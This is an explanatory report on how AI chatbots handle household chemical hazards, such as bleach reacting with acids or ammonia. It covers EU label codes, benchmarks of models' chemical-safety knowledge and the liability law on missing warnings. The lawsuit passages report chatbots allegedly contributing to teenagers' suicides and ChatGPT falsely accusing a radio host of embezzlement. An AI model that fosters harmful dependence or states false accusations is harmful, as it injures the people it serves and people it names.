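Chloramine vapour is also an irritant and can be dangerous in enclosed spaces, according to Sevron, which sells chemical safety software.

European labels have two supplementary statements for this danger. Their codes begin with "EUH", which marks them as European additions to the GHS, so a chatbot notice built only from standard GHS phrases would omit them.

| Code | Wording | When it applies |
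| --- | --- | --- |
| EUH031 | "Contact with acids liberates toxic gas" | Sodium hypochlorite solutions of 5% or more |
| EUH206 | "Warning! Do not use together with other products. May release dangerous gases (chlorine)" | Products for the public with more than 1% active chlorine |

The first threshold comes from the EU entry that ECHA (2016) recorded in an opinion on sodium hypochlorite. The second comes from an older Northern Irish rule, *Labelling particulars for dangerous substances, dangerous preparations and for certain other preparations*. A 4% supermarket bleach would get EUH206 but not EUH031, so its label would warn against combining it with other products but would not mention acids.

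Neither statement mentions ammonia, and EUH206 is so broad that it could seem to rule out using washing-up liquid in the same sink. A chatbot could improve on both by naming the product the user is about to add.

The hazards a system states also depend on which part of the safety data sheet it reads. In its sodium hypochlorite sheet, Brenntag, a chemical distributor, puts EUH031, the warning about acids, with the label elements in section 2. The warning about other products comes later in that section, under "Other hazards". Suppliers use section 10, on stability and reactivity, to list materials to keep apart. A program that copied only the label elements would include the acid warning but miss the broader one.

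The biggest gap is in the labels of acids that react with bleach. Both statements are assigned to bleach, so a label for vinegar or citric acid has neither, which is why the notice in the limescale example did not mention chlorine.

A developer could list the dangerous pairs of products, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty cleaning products need 20 individual notices but form 190 pairs. Grouping the products shortens the list, because "keep chlorine bleaches away from acids" and "keep chlorine bleaches away from ammonia" cover a large share of the dangerous pairs. The program then has to put each product in the right group, and a name like "toilet cleaner" isn't enough to do that, because the product could be a bleach or a strong acid.

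These two rules hold at any strength the user is likely to have, since weaker bleach can still give off gas, though less of it. A model can therefore state the mixing danger correctly without knowing the bottle's exact contents or being able to reproduce its label. This favours a specific warning over a copied notice when a question about bleach is vague.

### What models know from memory

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), the largest recent test of this kind of knowledge, concerns emergencies. It tests six models on three tasks, drawing on 1,035 hazardous materials in the guidebook that American emergency crews use after a spill or leak. The models were not allowed to look anything up.

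| Task | Best score | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convert between a chemical's common name and its other names, formula or code | 68.0% | GPT-4o |
| Recommend what responders should do | 52.7% | GPT-4o |
| Answer multiple-choice questions from hazardous-materials quizzes | 63.9% | GPT-4o |

The naming task is the most relevant to household questions because users nearly always start from a common name. Models did much better at translating between formal notations, such as a chemical formula and a systematic name, than at translations involving common names. The small model Phi-4 got 97.2% of the first kind right but only 48.7% of the second. Household names are also easy to confuse. For example, baking soda is used in cakes, but washing soda irritates the eyes and caustic soda burns skin.

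The models were also better at producing a chemical's common name than at working from one. Surana and colleagues considered this promising because responders need the common name to find the right page in their guidebook. The result is less encouraging for a chatbot, because the user supplies the common name and the model has to identify the substance.

For the second task, the researchers took 100 chemicals and asked separately about six subjects, including fire, protective clothing and first aid. Another model compared each answer with the guidebook and gave it no credit, half credit or full credit. Sensible advice that differed from the guidebook could lose marks, so GPT-4o's score of 52.7% doesn't mean that nearly half of its advice would have hurt someone.

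The problem with numbers is clearer. When the guidebook gave a quantity, such as an evacuation distance, the models gave the right kind of quantity only 20% of the time. When GPT-4o gave one, its average error was twice the correct value, enough to turn a 330-foot evacuation distance into 990 feet. The specialist chemistry model ChemLLM was off by 120 times the correct value on average, mostly because it overestimated. A household user who asks how much to dilute a cleaner also needs a number, and an overcautious answer could leave them with a disinfectant too dilute to work.

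The six models averaged 75.6% on quiz questions about hazard communication and workplace safety, and 46.5% on a more technical category that included chemical weapons and radiation. Household advice is closer to the first category. The internet also has a great deal of text about it, so models have had more chances to learn it.

*ChEmREF* measures what models know when asked directly, but one finding gives a hint of what they add unasked. Surana and colleagues manually reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers and found that the model often went beyond the question, for example by adding advice on protective equipment when asked only about fire. They counted this as a fault because responders have little time to read. Someone about to pour a descaler might benefit from extra advice if it were right for that product.

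GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all six models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor estimate of how well current chatbots would perform. The scores are more useful for showing which errors to look for in newer models, such as misread common names and missing quantities.

### Noticing a hazard nobody has mentioned

A model that can state that bleach reacts with acid may not mention it when someone asks about limescale. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by having models control a laboratory robot. The models received images from cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists, along with one of 164 tasks. Some tasks were harmless, and others were so dangerous that the right response was to refuse.

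One part of the test used multiple-choice questions. In the other, the models had to identify the unsafe features of the scene, work out what could go wrong and plan the robot's actions. Scores were on average 32% lower on the second part.

| | Multiple choice | Finding hazards and planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

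The two parts used different scoring, so stricter marking could explain some of the fall. But humans lost fewer than five points, which suggests that the models did find it harder to answer without a list of options. Sun and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for a model that can recite rules without applying them to the scene it is given. Quiz scores like those in *ChEmREF* may therefore overstate a model's ability.

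Part of the difficulty was probably visual. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 got 91.5% right when the question required reasoning about a hazard and 69.3% when it required seeing something, such as a warning symbol or a transparent flask. Humans scored 98.2% and 88.4%. A model might therefore do better with a typed question about a toilet than with a photograph of a label.

*LABSHIELD* tested newer models than *ChEmREF* did, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these are about a year old and their makers have since released stronger ones. *LABSHIELD* also told the models to look for hazards, which users don't do in an ordinary conversation about limescale.

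Neither benchmark measures whether a model would volunteer a warning about chlorine to someone who asked only about cleaning. A policy of selective warnings depends most on this ability. A suitable test would pair similar questions, such as one from a user who wants to descale a toilet they bleached this morning and one from a user who wants to descale a kettle. For the toilet, researchers would record whether the model named chlorine, and whether it did so before the step that uses acid. For the kettle, they would record whether it warned about bleach unnecessarily. Some questions should leave out the product's strength or brand, as real users do. The measured detection and false-alarm rates would replace the invented ones in the previous section.

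### Looking it up instead

A chatbot doesn't have to rely on memory. A system that fetched the supplier's own safety data sheet could work like this:

1. Identify the product from its brand name, strength and country, and ask the user for whichever of these is missing. A barcode would be better still.
2. Find the supplier's sheet and check that the product name and strength match.
3. Check the revision date and look for a newer version.
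4. Read the label elements and other hazards in section 2, then the materials to avoid in section 10.
5. Do the same for any other product that the user has mentioned or the answer recommends, and compare them.
6. Write the warning that this task needs, and link to the sheet.

The best evidence that looking things up helps comes from Tox-chat, a South Korean chatbot that answers questions about toxic chemicals from a government database. In *Building Resource-Constrained Language Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tried retrieving the passages whose wording was most similar to the question, but these were often irrelevant. They then asked experts how they searched. The experts checked whether the database had an entry for the substance, read its summary and list of contents, and opened only the section they needed. Tox-chat follows the same procedure and uses a separate model to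 extract the answer from long sections.

The researchers tested it on 50 scenarios written by people. In one, a scientist works with iodine vapour and worries about breathing it. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the database.

| Model | From memory | With database search | With search and extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 84% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 80% | – |
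| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 6% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 14% | 4% | 62% |

The search improved GPT-4o's answers by 26 percentage points and let a small, specially trained model beat an unaided GPT-4o. But before extra training, the smallest model did worse with the search tools than without them, because it never found a relevant document. The trained 8-billion-parameter model found at least one relevant document in 92% of cases, but only 68% of its answers agreed with the database.

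Tox-chat measures retrieval, and the users in its scenarios ask about toxicity directly, so it provides no evidence about volunteering a warning. The models are old, and with 50 scenarios, a single scenario changes a score by two points. The improvement is still large enough to make a strong case for giving a chatbot reference material to search.

### Wrong product

Cho and colleagues regard Tox-chat's answer to a question about "gallium hydroxide" as a success. GPT-4o described the substance, while Tox-chat rejected the name and redirected the user to gallium trichloride. Gallium hydroxide occurs naturally as the mineral söhngeite, though the researchers describe it as non-existent. Tox-chat seems to have treated a substance missing from its database as a mistake by the user, and offered the hazards of a different one.

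GPT-4o's description may still have been wrong, and few households own gallium hydroxide. But the same thing could easily happen with a brand of descaler. If the system can't find the brand, it may give the hazards of the nearest match, along with a reassuring link. It should instead tell the user that it has no safety data sheet for that product.

The safety data sheet for the wrong product can have nearly the same title as the right one. Univar Solutions' *Acetic Acid 20-23%* covers an irritant. The same supplier's *Acetic Acid 94-99%* (2025) covers a flammable liquid that causes severe burns, and includes advice to keep it away from sparks and open flames. Neither sheet is for kitchen vinegar, which doesn't need one because it is a food, so a search for "vinegar safety data sheet" may well lead to a sheet for an industrial product.

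A model can read the right safety data sheet and still give the wrong warning. Section 3 of a sheet lists the hazards of each ingredient, often in its pure form. In the sheet for the 20–23% acid, that section includes the codes for a flammable liquid and severe skin burns, and another column gives the concentration limits that explain why the diluted acid is only an irritant. The sheet for 3% hydrogen peroxide gives the product no hazard label in section 2, but section 3 lists seven hazard statements for hydrogen peroxide itself. A system that collected every code on the sheet would wrongly describe this mild antiseptic as a corrosive oxidizer.

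### Misread sheets

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026) measured how accurately models copy information from safety data sheets. They used ten sheets from manufacturers such as BASF and Merck and defined 235 pieces of information to extract, from the signal word to the first-aid instructions. The models received one section at a time and were told not to use information from any other, which would have reduced the risk of confusing an ingredient with the product.

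The best of four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 84% of the fields right when told to reason before answering. It missed 14% of the information in the sheets, and when a sheet had no information for a field, it filled in something anyway 11% of the time. In a hazard notice, the second error could mean an invented first-aid step.

Small error rates add up when a notice has several items. If each of six items had an 84% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all six would be right only about 35% of the time (0.84⁶). At 98% per item, the figure would be 89%. A one-sentence warning depends on fewer items, so the model has fewer chances to copy something wrongly.

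The models did better with extracted text than with the original pages. Gemini's average accuracy fell from 82% to 73% when it read the PDF directly, and GPT-4o's fell from 80% to 76% with images. Together with models' trouble seeing laboratory hazards, this suggests that a barcode or a typed product name would be safer than a photograph, at least for models of that age. A photograph is still better than a vague description such as "the stuff in the blue bottle".

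All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately a current chatbot would read the same ten sheets. The researchers supplied the correct sheet each time, so the study tested only reading. Grill and colleagues recommend that a person check important fields such as hazards, first aid and protective equipment. That would be impossible during a conversation, and the extraction alone took Gemini about 78 seconds per sheet. A developer could avoid both problems by extracting the information for popular products in advance, having someone check it, and repeating both steps when the supplier revises the sheet.

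### Outdated sheets and suppliers who disagree

Old safety data sheets stay online. One laboratory distributor's website has Panreac's *Acetic acid* (2021), version 10.01, and another sheet called *Acetic acid* (2025), version 10.05, which states that it replaces version 10.04. The two sheets may cover different products despite their similar version numbers, so a system should compare the supplier and article number before it discards the older one.

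The newest safety data sheet isn't always the right one, because the user may have bought the bottle before the manufacturer changed the recipe. In that case the label on the bottle is better evidence than anything on the supplier's website, and the chatbot should say so if the two disagree.

Suppliers also classify the same chemical differently. In the EU they report their classifications to ECHA's public inventory, *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria*. One entry for hydrogen peroxide puts solutions of 50% to 70% in two different categories of skin corrosion. Another lists respiratory irritation from 35%, which is missing from the first entry's concentration limits. Tukes lists "highly flammable liquid and vapour" among suppliers' classifications of hydrogen peroxide, but concluded that the evidence doesn't support classifying it as a flammable liquid in any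 category.

In comments on sodium hypochlorite published by ECHA, a Dutch authority said that differences in concentration partly explain its many classifications. Two suppliers can label it differently and both be right if one sells a 3% solution and the other a 14% one. A system that averaged their labels, or combined every warning from both, would not describe either product accurately.

Agreement between suppliers is weaker evidence than it looks, because EU rules let a company adopt a classification from another company in its supply chain as long as it doesn't change the product's composition. Five matching sheets could therefore repeat one company's mistake, and inspections have found many mistakes. Where the EU has an official entry for a chemical, a system can check suppliers against it, but it should compare the wording as well as the codes. In one table, for example, Tukes attaches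 the code for severe burns to a poisoning category and the code for harmful vapour to skin corrosion.

A system can tell that a bleach contains hypochlorite and a descaler contains an acid without knowing whether the bleach is 4% or 5%, or which supplier has the better safety data sheet. For most household questions, identifying those ingredients is enough, and it is much easier than getting the exact label wording right.

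Looking up hazards also doesn't use the user's attention. A developer could have the system check every question that names a chemical, even those that sound harmless, and show a warning only when it finds a danger in what the user is about to do.

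## Who has a legal duty to warn?

American and European hazard communication laws place their duties on businesses that supply chemicals or employ people who work with them. A company that sells bleach therefore has to put warnings on the bottle, but a chatbot that explains how to use the bleach is outside those rules. Someone who gets hurt can still sue the chatbot's developer under general rules on negligence and defective products, though courts have only begun to work out how those rules apply to chatbots.

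### American workplaces and homes

OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard requires manufacturers and importers to classify chemicals, label them and write the safety data sheets. It requires employers to keep the sheets available and train their staff. The standard at first covered only manufacturing. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1987) extended it to every employer whose workers are exposed to hazardous chemicals.

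Supermarket products used at work are sometimes exempt from OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard. According to J. J. Keller's *When OSHA HazCom Applies to Consumer Products at Work* (2026), the exemption holds only if employees use the product as its manufacturer intended, and for about as long and as often as a consumer would. It probably covers an office worker who wipes down a desk, but not a cleaner who uses the same spray all day. The cleaner's employer has to provide the safety data sheet and training, and giving staff a chatbot would not meet that duty. The standard places no duty to the cleaner on the chatbot's developer.

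The main American law for products used at home is the Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960, whose full title on GovInfo refers to "packages of hazardous substances intended or suitable for household use". The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) says the warnings go on the immediate container, to help people store and use the product safely and to tell them about first aid. According to an archived CPSC summary, the act covers anything that may foreseeably end up in or around a home, including in a garage or shed. Wagner's *Precautionary Labeling for Consumer Products*, a presentation for the cleaning industry's trade association, puts the primary responsibility on manufacturers and on distributors who sell under their own brand.

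The American rules come closer to covering chatbots where they deal with literature that accompanies a product. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) has a section on this literature, and the act requires it to repeat the label's warnings if it gives directions for use. People ask chatbots for such directions, but a general chatbot's answer about limescale doesn't accompany a product. If a manufacturer printed a code on its descaler that led to its own chatbot, a regulator could argue that the answers had become part of the product's instructions, and the duty to warn would then fall on the manufacturer as supplier.

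### The EU's rules on advertisements and online offers

The EU's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) also applies to suppliers. Manufacturers, importers and businesses that use chemicals to make other products must classify, label and package chemicals before putting them on the market, as Cuatrecasas' *The revised Regulation on Classification, Labelling and Packaging of Chemicals* (2024) explains. CLP is the best precedent for a chatbot notice because it also requires hazard information in some texts that are separate from the product.

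Under the older version of the rule, an advertisement for a hazardous substance had to mention its hazard classes or categories. Advertisements for mixtures, which include most household cleaners, had to mention the types of hazard shown on the label only if people could order the product without seeing the label first.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) replaced this with a rule much closer to a full hazard notice. Advertisements would have to carry the pictograms, signal word, hazard statements and European supplementary statements, and those aimed at the public would add "Always follow the information on the product label." Radio and other advertisements without pictures could leave out the pictograms and signal word. Advertisements could not call a hazardous product "non-toxic" or "ecological". Online offers would have to show all the label elements,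 including the precautionary statements.

The regulation requires more hazard information in offers than in advertisements because offers come later, when an online buyer has no other chance to see the label before paying. It treats an advertisement as information designed to promote a product, whether or not anyone pays for the promotion, and an offer as an invitation to conclude a purchase.

These requirements have never become compulsory. They were due to apply from 1 July 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates postponement of application dates for revision of ‘CLP’ regulation*. In October 2025 the Parliament voted by 441 to 108 for a delay, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) moved the date to 1 January 2028. The stated reasons were excessive administrative burdens and costs, and that the European Commission had already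 proposed to simplify the same rules, so companies could have had to redesign their advertisements twice.

The simplification is part of a package called Omnibus VI, and the EU institutions negotiated over how much hazard information advertisements must contain. In 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wanted to let suppliers choose between several options, one of which was only to tell consumers to look at the hazard information where they buy the product. The Parliament's committees wanted every advertisement to the public to include the pictograms or the signal word, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*. The compromise of June 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is closer to the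 committees' version. Its preamble calls for pictograms or signal words and an invitation to read the label, but not for all the hazard information.

| Version | Advertisement to the public | Online offer to the public | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the revision | Hazard classes or categories for a substance; types of hazard for a mixture, if people can order before seeing the label | No separate rule | Already applies |
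| 2024 revision | Pictograms, signal word, hazard and supplementary statements, and a reminder to follow the label | All label elements | 1 July 2026, later 1 January 2028 |
| 2026 simplification | Pictograms or signal word, and an invitation to read the label | All label elements | 1 January 2030 |

The Parliament gave the package its final approval on 22 October 2026 (Premium Beauty News, *EU*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported on 19 November that ministers had approved it too, and that it was due to be published in the EU's Official Journal before the end of the year. Until the new rules start, suppliers can follow either the new rules or the old ones.

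The EU therefore chose something close to a universal label notice for advertisements, then dropped most of it before it had applied to anyone. The Council of the EU says that too much hazard information makes advertisements "cluttered, difficult to interpret or commercially impractical", a reason that would also apply to chatbots. But the main purpose of the package was to save businesses money. No consumer test had shown that the longer advertisements failed, so the decision to drop the requirements is better evidence of what companies would accept than of how to keep people safe.

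### When a chatbot sells the product

Even the 2024 version does not cover an answer that only discusses a chemical. An explanation of how citric acid dissolves limescale does not promote a product or invite anyone to buy one, so it is closer to a household column in a newspaper than to an advertisement.

A supermarket's shopping assistant could create a legal duty to warn. If it recommends a particular brand of descaler, it may be advertising, and if it offers to add the bottle to the basket, it is probably making an offer. From 2030 the supermarket would then have to show the customer that product's label elements. The duty would come from the sale and cover one known product, so the assistant would not have to guess what is in the bottle. Online marketplaces also have to design their sites so that sellers can display this information. An assistant that completed purchases inside a conversation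 would need a place to display it.

The June text does mention chatbots, but in a rule about suppliers' contact details. Suppliers will have to give a digital contact, such as an email address, and a chatbot does not count as one.

None of these laws forbids a developer to warn. They leave a gap because legislators wrote them for companies that know what they are selling. That gap doesn't mean a warning about chlorine would be unwise. A chatbot also shouldn't repeat fifteen phrases just because a law requires them on a drum of solvent.

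### The mushroom guide

If no statute requires a warning, an injured user has to rely on liability law. The American case that most favours developers is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two people had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them, but had not written or edited the book.

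The court rejected every claim. It reasoned that product liability law covers physical things, and that although a book is a physical object, the ideas in it are not a product. Strict liability, which makes a seller pay for a defect even if the seller wasn't careless, could deter people from publishing. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

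The injured readers also argued that the publisher should have included a warning. They suggested two, both general disclaimers rather than warnings about particular mushrooms. The first would have stated that the book was incomplete and that readers should not rely on it alone. The court replied that the publisher could not know which warnings were needed without analysing the contents, which it had no duty to do. The second would have stated that the publisher had not investigated the text. The court considered this unnecessary because publishers don't guarantee accuracy.

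In a 1988 case involving a household chemical, a federal court in Maryland refused to hold a publisher liable for the contents of a nursing textbook. A nursing student had been injured when she consulted the book and treated her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema.

However, the *Winter* court left open whether software could be a product. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products when errors in them contributed to plane crashes. The *Winter* judges compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be like a compass. A chatbot that gives cleaning advice resembles both the compass and the book, because it is software that produces text.

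Developers also have a weaker claim to be treated as publishers than Putnam's did, because Putnam's only distributed a book that someone else wrote. A developer trains the model that composes the answer, tests it, and can change how it behaves for everyone the following week.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies go ahead. The company runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of them, and her claims included failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech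 protected by the First Amendment.

This ruling by one trial judge decided only whether the case could continue, and other courts need not follow it. No appeal in the case will resolve the question, because the company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI has also been sued for failure to warn. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT, and seven more lawsuits followed that November. These complaints concern suicide and emotional dependence, so they are an uncertain guide to a case about bleach.

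*Winter* and the Florida ruling can be reconciled in principle, since both separate the product from the ideas in it, but the distinction is hard to apply. If the Reddit user had followed ChatGPT's recipe for cleaning bins, breathed in chlorine and sued, OpenAI's lawyers would say that the complaint was about a sentence, as in *Winter*. The user's lawyers would say that OpenAI had released software with no check for well-known dangerous mixtures, which is a design defect. Both descriptions would be accurate. The user's argument becomes more persuasive as such checks become cheaper and more common, so developers who build them may raise the standard for those who don't.

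A missing warning is harder to bring under product liability law than a dangerous recipe is. If a model answered a question about vinegar correctly and the user later added bleach, the complaint is that the answer should have included another sentence. The readers in the mushroom case made nearly the same argument.

European law similarly distinguishes information from products. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble still excludes information from the meaning of "product",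 so European courts will face the same argument about whether a chatbot's answer is a product or information.

### Warnings written for a judge

This legal uncertainty gives developers a reason to add boilerplate warnings. After an accident, a lawyer can show a jury an answer that lacked a warning, but users won't sue over a useless warning they scrolled past. A fixed notice is also easy to defend because the company can prove that it appeared every time. Businesses face much the same incentive to add warnings under Proposition 65.

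Disclaimers have helped OpenAI in court. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. The same disclaimer would help much less in a failure-to-warn case, which depends on whether the user learned of the danger rather than on what a reader would believe.

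Older cases about household chemicals suggest that a vague warning may not protect the company that wrote it. In *Murray v. Wilson Oak Flooring* (1973), a man was using a floor adhesive when its vapour exploded. The label told users to keep the adhesive away from fire and flame and not to use it near them. A federal appeals court held that a jury could find this warning inadequate, because a user might not realize from the word "near" that vapour could reach pilot lights several feet away. Stripping glue with acetone in a basement that has a gas water heater poses almost the same danger.

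A warning's position and strength can matter as well. In 1962 another appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of a furniture polish that had killed a baby. The label said the polish might be harmful if swallowed, but the warning was inconspicuous among the directions, and a parent would not have understood from it that a small amount could be fatal.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary that many courts follow, sellers generally have no duty to warn of obvious or widely known dangers, partly because such warnings can make people ignore the ones that matter. A developer would have trouble arguing that the danger of chlorine from mixing bleach and vinegar is widely known, given how few of the CDC's respondents picked the advice not to mix them.

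A hazard label may protect the manufacturer more than copying it protects a developer. Federal law stops states from requiring different cautionary labels on household chemicals, so a manufacturer whose label complies can often defeat a claim that the label should have said more. That protection covers product labelling, which probably doesn't include a chatbot's answer. A developer whose chatbot reproduced the citric acid label exactly would still have to explain why an answer about cleaning a toilet didn't mention bleach.
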